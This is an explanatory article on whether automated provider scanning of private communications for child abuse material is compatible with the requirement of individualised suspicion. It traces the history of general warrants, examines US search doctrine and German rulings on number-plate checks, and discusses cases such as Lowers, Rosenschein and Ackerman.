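# Individualised suspicion and the automated scanning of private communications

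## Individualised suspicion and how automated scanning works

Individualised suspicion is a fact-based reason to think that a particular person or account is connected to a crime. Many legal systems require it before the police may read someone's letters, search a home or tap a phone. Automated scanning of private communications operates without it. The company that runs an email, messaging or storage service (the provider) uses software to check every file that its users send or upload, and reports the files that look illegal. Most of this scanning looks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Supporters value scanning because it finds offenders and victims whom nobody has reported, while critics regard it as a search of everybody.

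Automated scanning reverses the order of an investigation based on individualised suspicion, in which police identify a suspect before they search. Suppose a detective learns from a witness that a certain man trades abuse images by email. The detective writes down what the witness saw, swears to it before a judge and asks for a warrant to search that man's account.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Virginia and the Carolinas, decided a case involving automated scanning in *United States v. Lowers* (2026). On 20 September 2019 someone put 156 files into a new Google storage account, used it for less than half an hour and never came back. Nothing in the court's account suggests that the police had heard of this person. Google's software compared the files with a list of known abuse images, and all 156 matched. Three days later Google sent a report, and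 the search for a suspect began. The police took fourteen months to reach Nico Lowers, then aged 21.

### Where the rule came from

The demand for suspicion before a search grew out of English lawsuits over the press and an American dispute over customs. In November 1762 the Earl of Halifax, a secretary of state, ordered four royal messengers to seize John Entick, a writer for the weekly paper *The Monitor*, along with his books and papers. Halifax had a suspect, because a bookseller had informed against Entick, but the warrant did not describe the papers. The messengers spent four hours in the house, read what they chose and took some of it away.

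Entick sued for trespass, and in *Entick v. Carrington* (1765) Lord Camden, chief justice of the Court of Common Pleas, declared the warrant void. He compared it with a warrant to search for stolen goods, which English law allowed. The applicant for such a warrant had to swear that a theft had taken place and that the goods were in a named place. He also had to attend the search and identify the goods, and if they were not there he was himself a trespasser. In Entick's case, nobody had sworn that he kept criminal papers at home, and the messengers' orders to take everything set no limit on what they could seize.

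Camden also answered the argument that such searches catch offenders. He said that English law did not provide for searches of papers even in cases of murder or rape, and asked whose house would be safe "if suspicion at large should be a ground of search". His exact wording is uncertain. Lincoln's Inn, the London barristers' society, points out that the famous report of the judgment was not published until 1781, and that two manuscripts written closer to the event lack his most celebrated lines.

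Halifax's other warrant, issued in April 1763, was worse because it named nobody. It ordered the messengers to find whoever had written, printed and published issue 45 of *The North Briton*. They searched at least five houses and arrested 49 people, most of them innocent, according to vLex's *Fourth Amendment, Historical Origins of*. *The Original Fourth Amendment* (Donohue, 2016) describes two of the resulting lawsuits. John Wilkes, the politician behind the paper, won £1,000. Dryden Leach, a printer who spent four days in custody before Halifax concluded that he had not printed the issue, won £400. In Leach's case, Lord Mansfield objected that the messengers had been left to choose whom to arrest. He said the "magistrate ought to judge" and the officer should receive definite directions.

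A general warrant names no particular person, place or thing and leaves the choice to the officer. In April 1766 the House of Commons declared general warrants illegal except where an act of Parliament provided for them, which left Parliament free to bring them back.

In the American colonies, writs of assistance allowed customs officers to enter any house by day to look for smuggled, untaxed goods. The writs named no house, and the officers did not have to account to a court afterwards. Boston's merchants challenged them in 1761, and Adams, a young lawyer who was present, recorded both sides in *Abstract of the Argument*. Jeremiah Gridley, for the customs officers, conceded that the writs took away "the common privileges of Englishmen" but defended them as necessary. He argued that raising revenue for fleets and armies mattered more than locking up thieves or even murderers, and that officers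 could already break into houses to catch those criminals.

James Otis, representing the town, argued that an officer should have to show a magistrate, under oath, probable grounds for searching a particular place. He told the court about a customs officer named Ware, whom a judge had summoned for swearing or for breaking the Sabbath. Ware responded by searching the judge's house from attic to cellar, and then the constable's house.

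Otis lost, but historians generally agree, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Warrant Clause*, that the Americans who wrote the Fourth Amendment adopted his argument along with the rulings for Wilkes and Entick. The first half of the amendment, in force since 1791, secures people "in their persons, houses, papers, and effects, against unreasonable searches and seizures". The second half requires every warrant to be based on "probable cause, supported by Oath or affirmation", and to describe specifically the place to search and the persons or things to seize.

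Scholars still dispute how the two halves fit together. Donohue reads them as one rule, under which officials needed a specific warrant unless they were pursuing a known felon. Akhil Amar, the legal scholar she argues against, reads them separately. In his view, a search need only be reasonable, and the second half only limits the warrants that judges issue. The Heritage Foundation's essay makes a clear historical answer harder to reach, noting that constables in 1791 were probably free to act without a warrant and that hardly anyone had thought about the issue. The choice between the readings matters for scanning. If the state itself checked everyone's email, the check would be unconstitutional under Donohue's reading because it lacked a specific warrant, while under Amar's, judges would weigh its benefits against its intrusion.

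### What the standards require

Probable cause is a fair probability that evidence of a crime will be found in the place the police want to search. This standard rules out searches based on a hunch or made only in the hope of finding something. A detective who can say only that somebody in a block of flats probably has illegal images does not have probable cause to search any one flat.

Reasonable suspicion is a lower standard than probable cause in American law. The Supreme Court accepted it in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) for brief stops and pat-downs in the street. The officer must be able to point to specific facts, but they need not make a crime probable. This standard prevents stops on a whim, but it is not ordinarily enough to open someone's mail. European lawyers use the phrase differently, usually for the factual grounds police need before putting a named person under surveillance.

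Particularity is the requirement that a warrant describe exactly what place officers may search and what they may seize. A warrant to search one email account for abuse images does not permit them to read a neighbour's account or look for evidence of tax fraud. Entick's warrant lacked particularity about his papers.

Prior approval by a judge also guards against overconfidence and hindsight. An officer who is sure of a suspect's guilt is a poor judge of the evidence for it, and the evidence looks stronger after a successful search than it did before. American courts therefore refuse to let the result of a search justify it, and the Fourth Circuit repeated in *Lowers* that finding contraband does not make a warrantless search reasonable in retrospect.

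All of this applies only if the state has conducted a search. In *Katz v. United States* (1967) the Supreme Court held that federal agents had searched Charles Katz when they recorded his calls with a device on top of a telephone booth, although nothing had entered the booth. Courts adopted the test in Justice Harlan's concurring opinion, under which a search occurs when the state intrudes on privacy that a person actually expects and society accepts that expectation as reasonable.

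In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court applied that idea to phone-location records that Google held. It likened them to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them.

The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and communications. Both permit limits that have a basis in law and are proportionate, meaning suitable for their aim, necessary for it and not excessive. Neither guarantee has an explicit requirement for a warrant or probable cause, so European judges have had to work out when a measure can lawfully be indiscriminate, meaning that it covers everyone who uses a service, whether or not anything links them to a crime.

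### One image, from upload to police file

Automated scanning relies on a list made before the user does anything. Google trains certain staff, whom it calls Reviewers, on the federal definition of CSAM. When an employee comes across a suspicious file, a Reviewer opens it and decides whether it appears to meet the definition. If it does, the Reviewer labels it by category, Google's software computes a hash, a short code derived from the file, and the hash goes on the list. As far as the evidence in *Lowers* shows, Google does not keep the picture itself.

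When a user uploads an image, Google computes its hash and compares it with the list. A match flags the file as probably illegal. A Reviewer may then open the file to confirm the match, but Google sometimes skips that step, reasoning that someone at Google has already seen the same picture or a very similar one. In *Lowers*, a Reviewer opened 31 of the 156 files.

Google does this scanning voluntarily, but if it finds apparent CSAM, federal law requires it to send a report, called a CyberTip, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the report on to the police. Google's CyberTips indicate whether anyone at the company looked at a file before sending it. An NCMEC employee opened the same 31 files as the Reviewer and concluded from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, that the upload came from Bedford County, Virginia.

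That was wrong. The report sat in the sheriff's office there for about six months before an investigator asked the internet company for the subscriber's address, which was in Chesapeake, in another part of the state. Jennifer Rider, a Chesapeake detective, opened at least three of the files that nobody at Google or NCMEC had viewed. American appeals courts disagree about whether an officer may do that without a warrant. Rider then obtained warrants for the account and, later, the house.

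A couple lived there with children aged 8 and 13. Police seized ten devices and found no CSAM on any of them. The father happened to mention an older son who had recently moved to Raleigh, North Carolina. Officers found four abuse videos among the deleted files on the son's phone, and more than a thousand images on a flash drive and a hard drive in his flat. The prosecution charged Lowers over that material and not over the 156 files that had started the investigation.

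The scan identified files and an account. The IP address led police to a household, and they needed conventional police work to identify a person. Even when a flag is correct about the file, police can still go to the wrong home.

### Hashes, classifiers and what each can find

Providers use three kinds of detection technology. The first, cryptographic hashing, matches only exact copies. SHA-256, a common standard, turns any file into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. If a messaging app recompresses a listed photograph to save space, the new copy no longer matches.

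A perceptual hash tolerates such changes because software computes it from how the picture looks. One simple version shrinks the image to a grid of eight by eight grey squares, works out the average brightness, and writes 1 for each square lighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. A recompressed copy yields nearly the same 64 digits. The software counts the positions at which two codes differ and declares a match if the number falls below a limit, say, five. This tolerance also means that different pictures can match by mistake. A pale face against a dark wall and a white plate on a dark table, for example, may produce similar codes. Commercial systems measure more than this simple version does, but they rely on the same sort of tolerance.

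Courts do not always distinguish between cryptographic and perceptual hashing. The Fourth Circuit describes hashing as a pixel-by-pixel process that gives each file a unique serial number, which fits a cryptographic hash. But in the same case, a Google employee's affidavit refers to finding "exact or very similar" images, which sounds like perceptual hashing. The evidence did not establish how often Google's method matches two different files.

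Both types of hash find only known material, meaning images that someone has already confirmed as illegal and put on a list. A typical example is a photograph that police seized ten years ago and that still circulates. New material, such as a picture an abuser took this morning, is not yet on any list.

To find new material, a provider needs a classifier, a machine-learning model trained on examples that people have labelled legal or illegal. The classifier gives each unfamiliar image a score, perhaps 0.93 out of 1, and the provider sets the minimum score for flagging an image. Some innocent images are hard to classify because the context that makes them innocent is not in the picture, as when a mother sends the family doctor a photograph of a rash on her toddler's groin.

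Grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online with the aim of sexual abuse, may involve no images. An adult might ask a twelve-year-old whether her parents are home, then suggest a different app, then tell her to keep the chat secret. A classifier for grooming has to analyse the whole conversation, because any one of those messages could come from a school friend.

These differences bear on the old objection to general warrants. Halifax's warrant against Entick named him but did not specify which papers were sought. Hash-matching searches everyone, but only for material precisely specified in advance by a list. A classifier also searches everyone, but its target is only a category of material, and the software determines what falls into it.

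### Why end-to-end encryption blocks the scan

This works only if the provider can read the file. Most online services encrypt data between the user's phone and the company's servers, but the company holds the keys and can decrypt what arrives. End-to-end encryption, which Signal and WhatsApp use for messages, keeps the keys on the users' devices. The sender's phone scrambles the file, the server passes the scrambled data along, and only the recipient's phone can restore it.

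A hash of the encrypted data is useless for matching, because the same picture produces different data each time a phone encrypts it, and a classifier would receive what is effectively noise. The provider may still know which accounts exchanged messages and when, and recipients can still report what they received. But any automatic check of the content has to happen on the phone or computer, before encryption or after decryption, so several proposals would move the scan there.

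## Whether a scan that reports only illegal material is a search

The rules on warrants and probable cause apply to a scan only if it counts as a search, whether it runs on a company's server or a user's phone. The most ambitious defence of scanning everyone is that the scan is not a search. Suppose the police themselves checked every email attachment in the country against a list of abuse images, using software that produced no output unless it found a match. On this view, a woman who emails her solicitor about her divorce loses nothing, because nobody learns anything about her, and a man who emails a listed image loses only the secrecy of his crime, which the law does not protect.

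The argument that such a scan is not a search has three premises. First, under *Katz*, the state conducts a search only when it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Second, nobody can reasonably expect privacy in possessing contraband, which is anything it is illegal to have. Third, the scan discloses only contraband. If all three are true, the police need no suspicion of anybody and may scan a whole population as freely as they may watch a public street.

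### Drug dogs and chemical tests

The U.S. Supreme Court first accepted reasoning of this kind in *United States v. Place* (1983). Drug agents took an air traveller's luggage after he refused to let them search it, and held it for 90 minutes so that a trained dog could sniff it. The Court ruled that they had kept the bags too long. That was enough to decide the case for the traveller, but the Court added that the sniff itself was not a search. The justices knew of no other technique so limited, since a sniff leaves the bag closed, exposes none of the lawful things inside and reveals only whether drugs are present.

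The traveller had not challenged the sniff, and neither side had briefed the point. Justice Blackmun thought it unwise to decide the question, and noted that a sniff might instead be a search so minor that reasonable suspicion would justify it.

Within a year, the U.S. Supreme Court considered another such technique in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), which is also the source of the private search doctrine. Federal Express employees had found bags of white powder in a damaged parcel and called in drug agents, who tested a trace of it. The Court reasoned that the test could show only whether the powder was cocaine, and "not even whether the substance was sugar or talcum powder". A positive result would therefore reveal only something that Congress had made it illegal to possess, even in private, and a negative result would reveal nothing of interest. The Court also distinguished privacy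 from the mere hope of escaping notice. The law does not protect a burglar's expectation that nobody will come to a summer cabin in the off season, even if it is well founded.

In both cases the agents already had grounds for suspicion. The U.S. Supreme Court removed that limit in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005). A state trooper stopped Caballes for driving at 71 miles an hour on an interstate highway. A second trooper arrived and walked a drug-detection dog around the car while the first wrote a warning ticket. The dog alerted at the boot, where the officers found marijuana. The justices assumed that the police knew nothing about Caballes except his speed. Six of them held that the police needed no suspicion of drugs, because a sniff that reveals only contraband "compromises no legitimate privacy interest".

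Illinois v. Caballes is the closest the Supreme Court has come to approving a suspicionless scan, but its holding covers a dog sniff during a lawful traffic stop. The police had stopped Caballes for speeding, although they had no reason to suspect him of carrying drugs. A scan of every email account is carried out without suspecting each account holder of any offence.

### The perfect search

Adler, then a law student, considered where this reasoning would lead in *Cyberspace, general searches, and digital contraband* (1996), long before providers began matching hashes. He imagined a program that could examine hundreds of millions of files on people's computers and report to the authorities only the presence of contraband. He called this a "perfect search". His digital contraband included commercial software altered to remove its copy protection, as well as videos of child abuse.

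Adler used the program to separate two purposes the Fourth Amendment might serve. The amendment might only stop officials from learning private facts, in which case the perfect search does no harm, or it might also limit how much evidence of crime the state can collect. Before computers, nobody had to choose between these purposes, because an officer could not look for contraband in a desk without seeing the letters in it. Adler suspected that the old limits had sheltered a "pocket of privacy" in which people could resist the state's demands. He found that the property-based approach courts used from the 1880s to the late 1960s protected people from his program much more than the modern balancing of interests would.

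Hardly anyone would defend a private space for keeping abuse images. Adler's point is harder to dismiss for other contraband, because a government that can enforce any ban on possession perfectly, and at almost no cost, has gained power even where the ban is unjust.

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, made a broader claim while defending the National Security Agency's surveillance of Americans' communications. In *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, Posner (2005) wrote that machine processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not a sentient being. He also said computers protect privacy, because their sifting keeps most data away from intelligence officers. A writer on the privacy blog TeachPrivacy found the argument startling. A critic in The New York Review of Books wrote that Posner would allow computers to screen every call and email in the country for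 suspicious patterns of words.

Posner's claim needs a different defence from Adler's thought experiment, because Adler's program reports only contraband. The computers Posner described look for names, addresses and phone numbers of possible intelligence value, and officers then read whatever the computers select. He accepted that some of this material would belong to innocent people, such as the unwitting neighbours of terrorists. The absence of a human reader can therefore justify only the computers' sifting. Posner defended the officers' reading by claiming that officials were unlikely to use the data for blackmail or intimidation, because American government leaked too much to keep such an abuse secret.

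Orin Kerr, a scholar of the Fourth Amendment, argued in a 2005 article that a search occurs when a person sees the data or information about it. On that view, what happens inside the computer is not yet a search, but the report on an officer's screen may be. A federal court in Pennsylvania considered a related question in 2008, after government examiners had copied the hard drive of a man named Crist and computed hashes of its files. The court ruled that they had conducted a search because the process made every file, picture and browsing history available for review, as Schneier on Security's *U.S. Court Rules that Hashing = Searching* shows in an excerpt from the ruling. Kerr thought the result generally correct but noted how little analysis supported it. The decision does not settle whether using Adler's program would be a search, because the examiners could open anything on their copy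 of the whole drive, whereas his program would give an officer only the alert.

### Private places

Justice Brennan's opinion in *Jacobsen* recognised the danger of a search that reveals only illegal material. He agreed that testing the powder was not a search, since hardly anyone would pack a legal substance in four plastic bags inside a taped tube. But he objected that the majority had considered only what the test revealed. In earlier cases, the U.S. Supreme Court had looked at where people kept a thing and how they had hidden it. It protected a locked footlocker even though it held drugs, and a phone booth call even though the caller was discussing a crime.

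Brennan wrote that under the majority's rule, the police could let a cocaine-sniffing dog roam the streets, or scan everyone who passed a street corner. With a good enough device, they could drive through a neighbourhood and identify every home with cocaine in it. He also pointed out that if a court decides a technique is not a search, the Fourth Amendment does not require it to be reasonable, so judges have no occasion to consider how accurate it is, or whether the police use it selectively or on everyone.

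In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal agents had needed a warrant to point a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's house in Oregon. Scanning the house from a parked car, the agents had found that part of it was unusually hot, as it would be if he were growing marijuana under strong lamps. They later found more than 100 plants. The Court said that in a home "all details are intimate details", and that the protection of the home had never depended on the quality or quantity of what officers learned.

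Four years later, in *Caballes*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained *Kyllo* differently. It said the imager could detect lawful activity, such as the hour at which "the lady of the house" took her bath, while a drug dog could not. The two explanations lead to different results for Brennan's cocaine detector. Police may point a device that registers only cocaine at every house in the street if *Kyllo* depended on the imager's ability to detect lawful activity, but not if it depended on the target being a home.

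The Court avoided the choice in *Florida v. Jardines*. Miami police, acting on an unverified tip, took a drug dog onto Joelis Jardines's front porch, where it sniffed the base of the door and sat down to signal that it smelled drugs. Florida argued that a dog which detects only drugs cannot affect any legitimate privacy. The U.S. Supreme Court (2013) held that the sniff was a search because the officers had physically entered Jardines's property to gather evidence, so it did not need to decide the privacy question. It cited *Entick v. Carrington* for the rule against setting foot on a neighbour's land without permission. Justice Kagan and two colleagues would have ruled for Jardines on privacy grounds too, comparing the dog to a stranger on the porch with very powerful binoculars.

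These cases protect the home more clearly than they protect an email account. The Fourth Circuit compared a digital file to a sealed envelope, which strongly protects it from being opened. But the suitcase in *Place* was closed too, and the U.S. Supreme Court still allowed the sniff. The property reasoning in *Jardines* may matter more for scans on a person's own device. In that case, the Court cited its 2012 ruling that police conduct a search when they attach a tracker to a car. Police who installed a scanner on someone's phone would face a similar objection.

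### False alerts

Justice Souter, dissenting in *Caballes*, disputed the premise that a dog reacts only to contraband. "The infallible dog, however, is a creature of legal fiction," he wrote. One court had accepted a dog that gave false alerts between 7% and 38% of the time. In a study that Illinois itself had cited, dogs in artificial tests gave false positives 12.5% to 60% of the time, depending on the length of the search. According to Reason's *Four-Legged Warrants*, the *Chicago Tribune* reviewed traffic stops in the city's suburbs from 2007 to 2009. Police found drugs or drug paraphernalia in only 44% of the vehicles to which dogs had alerted. Some of the other vehicles may have carried drugs earlier, so an alert that led to no find was not necessarily the dog's mistake.

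Mistaken alerts do not necessarily defeat the argument. A commentary on FindLaw called them logically irrelevant to whether a sniff is a search, and the *Caballes* majority noted that a mistaken alert does not in itself reveal anything private. If a dog alerts at a boot that holds only a spare tyre, the officer learns nothing about the driver's life until he opens the boot. Souter answered that police use dogs to justify opening things, so a court should treat the sniff as the first step of the search that follows.

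Souter's argument is the stronger one for scanned files, because the alert and the file usually travel together. In the *Lowers* case, Google sent all 156 files with its report. If the software had matched a family photograph by mistake, Google would have sent that too, and an officer could have opened it. The trial judge had treated the detective's opening of the files as equivalent to the chemical test in *Jacobsen*. The Fourth Circuit rejected the comparison because a person who opens a file sees whatever is in it, while a chemical test gives only a yes or a no.

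The majority in *Jacobsen*, however, found no search because the chance of compromising a legitimate interest was "much too remote", a standard that does not require perfect accuracy. A scanner with a very low error rate might meet it, but the prosecution would have to prove that rate.

### Who controls the list

Whoever controls a hash list can make the software look for a political leaflet by adding the leaflet's code, and users would have no way of noticing. A chemical test for cocaine cannot be repurposed in this way. One of the codes in Google's report on Lowers begins 9d9df8fb, and nobody can tell from such a string what picture it stands for. To confirm that a list contains only abuse images, somebody has to examine the original images.

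A scan's list could also include material that the reasoning in *Jacobsen* doesn't cover. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court limited that reasoning to contraband and noted that private possession of some things may be legitimate even when distributing them is illegal. It cited *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protected a man's right to keep obscene films at home. Abuse images fall outside that protection, since possessing them is a federal crime. But if officials added obscene films of adults to the list, or extremist pamphlets that people may lawfully read, the scan would reveal lawful possessions and the argument would no longer apply.

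Ferguson (2024) argues that "rummaging", the indiscriminate acquisition of personal information by government agents, is a constitutional harm in its own right, and that courts have neglected it by concentrating on expectations of privacy. He traces the fear that officials would abuse their search powers from the writs of assistance to today's digital cases. A scan confined to contraband acquires very little information about most people, so at first it is a poor example of rummaging. The fear of abuse still applies, because officials could use the same system to search for other material.

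Supporters can reply that a statute could fix the contents of the list and appoint independent auditors. These measures would be a real safeguard, but if the scan is not a search, the Fourth Amendment does not require them and a later legislature could remove them.

Scanning may also change how people behave. A parent who knows that software checks every picture may decide not to send a doctor a photograph of a child's rash, even if mistakes are rare, because a mistake could have terrible consequences. Evidence on how people feel about such checks is indirect. Adler cites a survey by Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher in which people judged tapping a company's hard drive to be almost exactly as intrusive as searching a student's room. But that question concerned an ordinary intrusion, so the answers do not show how people would rate a program that reported only illegal material.

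### From exact copies to conversations

A cryptographic hash comes closest to the perfect search, since it matches only exact copies, apart from negligibly rare coincidences. When a judge in *Lowers* asked how accurate Google's algorithm was, the government's lawyer gave a figure of 1 in 9.2 quintillion, then admitted that no expert in the case had supplied it. Even if that figure is right, it measures the chance that two different files share a code, not how often a reviewer puts a lawful picture on the list. The Fourth Circuit cited a 2024 case, *United States v. Holmes*, in which Facebook reported a match and an FBI agent opened two images that did not meet the federal definition of CSAM. The premise that a scan reveals only contraband therefore holds for exact matching as long as the list is correct, but fails for every copy of a lawful picture listed by mistake.

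Perceptual hashing relaxes the match on purpose. Take the simple version with 64 digits and a limit of five, so that two codes match if they differ in four places or fewer. The number of codes that match any one entry on the list is then

1 + 64 + 2,016 + 41,664 + 635,376 = 679,121,

where the terms count the codes that differ in no places, one, two, three and four. Exact matching would accept one code. There are about 18 quintillion possible codes, so 679,121 is still a tiny fraction, but photographs do not spread evenly over them. Pictures with a similar layout of light and dark cluster together, and the arithmetic cannot give an error rate. For a perceptual hash, the premise becomes a claim that the scan reveals almost nothing except contraband. Whether that is good enough under *Jacobsen* depends on measurements of the particular system at its particular limit, and on how large a mistake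 is when the misidentified item is somebody's private photograph.

A classifier for new material does not report only illegal material, because no minimum score cleanly separates the illegal from the lawful. If the provider lowers the minimum from 0.93 to 0.80 to catch more abuse, it will also flag more innocent pictures. If the classifier looks for naked children, many of its mistakes will be pictures of children in the bath, on the beach and at the doctor's, which are among the most private that a family has. *Caballes* distinguished the drug dog from the thermal imager because the imager could detect lawful activity, such as a woman's bath. The classifier also exposes lawful activity, so on that test it is like the imager.

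A grooming detector flags text that, unlike contraband, is legal to possess. A chat in which an adult asks a twelve-year-old "Are your parents home?" is evidence of a crime only because of the adult's purpose. A reviewer has to read a good part of the conversation to judge whether the flag is right. Even a correct flag exposes the child's messages, which are lawful and may be about her family or her health. This is much closer to recording the phone calls in *Katz* than to using a drug-sniffing dog at an airport. Anyone arguing that it is not a search has to rely on Posner's claim about machines, which no longer applies once a human reviewer reads the messages.

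### Number plates in Germany

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has twice considered automated number-plate checks, which work similarly to hash-matching. A roadside camera photographs every passing plate, software compares the plate with a police list, and the system immediately deletes the record if there is no match.

In March 2008, the court struck down laws in the states of Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein, but it held that a driver whose plate produced no match suffered no interference with his right to informational self-determination. That right is a person's authority to decide in principle how others use his personal data. The holding applied only if the system compared the plate immediately and deleted it without trace before anybody could connect it with a person. If officials never learn that a driver passed, and nothing happens to him as a result, it is hard to say what he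 has lost. The reasoning in *Place* about the innocent traveller's suitcase was much the same.

The court abandoned that view on 18 December 2018, in a case about Bavaria. It held that the check interferes with the rights of every driver whose plate the system reads. It reasoned that the police capture innocent drivers' plates deliberately, because they can find the wanted car only by checking all the cars. They therefore have an interest in every plate, and a driver escapes further attention only because his plate produces no match. The court added that in a free society people should be able to travel without the state recording them at will, without having to account for their honesty and without feeling constantly watched. Instant deletion makes the interference less serious but does not undo the check.

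This reasoning fits message scanning well, since a provider can find a listed image only by checking everyone's messages. German judges can find that such a check is an interference and still uphold it if it is proportionate. The 2018 ruling, for example, allowed the police to check plates if the purpose was weighty enough and there was sufficient reason for the check.

American judges have less room to call something a search and still uphold it, because a search without a warrant is presumptively unconstitutional. In *Kyllo*, Justice Scalia suggested that this may be why the U.S. Supreme Court had said that looking at a house from the street is not a search, rather than calling it a reasonable search. Blackmun's suggestion in *Place*, a minor search that needs only reasonable suspicion, would have given American courts a middle category. It would not have helped defenders of universal scanning,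 because they have no grounds to suspect each individual user.

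## Scanning by companies and scanning ordered by the state

Even if scanning everyone's messages is a search, the Fourth Amendment applies only to searches by the government or someone acting for it. A landlord who reads a tenant's letters may break other laws, but he does not violate the amendment, and he can take what he finds to the police. Similarly, Google, Meta and Microsoft check their users' files by choice, so the amendment requires neither a warrant nor a reason to suspect the user. In the EU, privacy law also restricts companies, and even voluntary scanning of messages needs a legal basis.

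The American arrangement therefore depends on companies choosing to scan. Defendants have argued for years that the scanning is not voluntary, because federal law regulates what providers do with the results, protects those that moderate their services and funds the organisation that receives their reports.

### A duty to report but not to look

Section 2258A of title 18 of the United States Code requires a provider to send NCMEC a CyberTip about any apparent CSAM it knows of. In the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), Congress extended this duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of children into illegal sexual activity. It also increased how long a provider must preserve a report's contents from 90 days to a year.

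The same act raised the maximum fines for a provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report. For a company with at least 100 million monthly users, the maximum rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for a first failure and from $300,000 to $1 million for a later one.

Under subsection (f), which the U.S. Code (2022) heads "Protection of privacy", nothing in the section requires a provider to monitor its users or their communications, or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for illegal material. A large email company breaks the law if an employee opens an abuse photograph while handling a complaint and the managers decide not to report it. But if the company never checks anything and nobody complains, it has nothing to report and owes no fine.

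Companies have used this freedom very differently. In 2023 Apple sent NCMEC 267 reports, Google 1.47 million and Meta more than 30.6 million, according to The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit*. These figures do not show where most abuse images are, because people have more occasions to share pictures on a social network than on a storage service, and a company that does not look for known images will find few of them.

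The clause also protects prosecutions when a defendant claims that the state made Google search his account. The prosecution can reply that Congress expressly declined to require any search, and five federal appeals courts have relied on the clause to reject such claims.

### When a company acts for the state

A search can count as the government's even if no law requires it. The leading case, *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), concerned federal rules on testing railway workers for alcohol and drugs. One set of rules required railroads to have blood and urine tested after serious accidents. Another only authorised them to test breath or urine in certain other situations, such as after a worker broke the speed limit.

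The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment covered the optional tests too. The government had removed every legal barrier to testing, overriding state laws and union agreements. It had made clear it wanted the tests and a share of the results, and it had forbidden railroads to bargain away their power to test. Railroads had to take any worker who refused a test off safety-related duties. The Court said that whether a private party is the government's agent depends on how far the government takes part in that party's activities, considering all the circumstances.

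Under both section 2258A and the railway rules, the government wants the results and has a right to receive them. But section 2258A leaves providers free to promise their customers that they will not scan. A railway worker could not avoid the tests by negotiating with his employer, whereas a person who dislikes Google's scanning can store his photographs with a company that does not scan.

Some courts use a narrower test than the one in *Skinner*. In the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Mexico and five other states, a defendant must show both that the government knew of the search and acquiesced in it, and that the searcher meant to help the police rather than further its own ends. In the court's *United States of America v. Guy Rosenschein* (2025), the searcher was Chatstep, a small chatroom service that used PhotoDNA, Microsoft's image-matching program. Chatstep's reports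 led police to about 21,000 abuse images and videos in Rosenschein's home in Albuquerque.

Rosenschein argued that NCMEC had pushed Chatstep into cooperating. The evidence showed that NCMEC emailed the company several times and that Chatstep waited about a year before registering to send reports. Chatstep found PhotoDNA through a web search and had to apply twice before Microsoft approved it. The company feared that abuse images would drive away users and breach its advertisers' policies, and it valued the government's help as "free moderation". The court ruled that Chatstep and Microsoft had both acted for their own ends.

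The weakness of this test is that almost any company has a business reason to remove abuse images, so a defendant will rarely succeed on the second point. The railroads in *Skinner* also had business reasons, having enforced their own rules against drunkenness for about a century, but the U.S. Supreme Court still treated their tests as the government's. The better argument for the result in *Rosenschein* is that the government did little to bring about the scan.

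The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Andreas W. Rauch Sharak*, decided in February 2026, comes closer to *Skinner*. Google flagged four files in a Google Photos account in August 2021, and an employee opened all four before the company reported them. Rauch Sharak proposed a strict checklist under which either police encouragement or a law-enforcement purpose alone could make a search a government search. The court refused to treat any single factor as decisive.

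It contrasted Google's scan with a search in one of its own earlier cases. Police had arrested a man who swallowed a bag of suspected heroin, and an officer at the hospital helped give him the laxative that was used to recover it. That was a government search, although the hospital staff also had medical reasons for it. No officer took part in Google's scan, and the police became involved only after the company sent its CyberTip.

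Rauch Sharak's best argument was that several federal statutes together pushed Google into searching. Section 230, which shields online services from many claims over what their users post, also protects a provider that removes objectionable material in good faith. He argued that companies that did not scan, by contrast, could face liability. The court conceded that the statutes may encourage scanning, but found that they did not require or reward it. It also noted that he had not explained why a provider would face criminal liability for leaving abuse images in place.

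Almost every court that has considered the question agrees that providers act as private parties when they scan. The Wisconsin judges found no exception among federal appeals courts and state supreme courts. Their own ruling rests partly on limited evidence, though. The defendant had the burden of proof, and the trial court held no hearing at which he could question anyone from Google. A defendant with evidence that officials had negotiated the terms of a scan would have a stronger case.

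### NCMEC's place in the government

NCMEC is a private non-profit corporation, but the Tenth Circuit held in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) that it is a governmental entity. AOL's filter had stopped an email from Walter Ackerman because one of its four attached images matched a listed hash. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four images. Ackerman argued that this was a warrantless government search.

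Neil Gorsuch, who has since joined the U.S. Supreme Court, wrote the opinion and looked at what NCMEC does rather than how it is organised. Providers must report to NCMEC and to nobody else. Once NCMEC confirms receipt of a report, the provider must preserve the evidence as if a government agency had asked. NCMEC's staff may knowingly receive and examine abuse images, which would expose anyone else to prosecution. The federal government provided as much as 75% of its budget. The Supreme Court had already classed Amtrak, the national passenger railway, as governmental, and Gorsuch could not see how a "mere utility" could qualify if NCMEC did not.

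Gorsuch added that even if NCMEC were private, it had acted as the government's agent. Under the ordinary law of agency, an agent can have selfish motives, like a lawyer who bills a client by the hour, so he rejected the idea that any private purpose rules out agency. That reasoning is in tension with *Rosenschein*, in which the same court relied on Chatstep's business motives nine years later. The court distinguished the two cases by pointing out that Congress funds NCMEC to fight child exploitation but has told providers that they need not search.

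Under *Ackerman*, the boundary between private and state action falls where a CyberTip reaches NCMEC. A company can scan millions of accounts without triggering the Fourth Amendment, but an NCMEC analyst who opens a file that nobody at the company has viewed may be conducting a government search. In a later appeal by Ackerman, the Tenth Circuit (2020) noted that its first decision had left hard questions open, including whether people keep constitutional protection for information they have given to a company.

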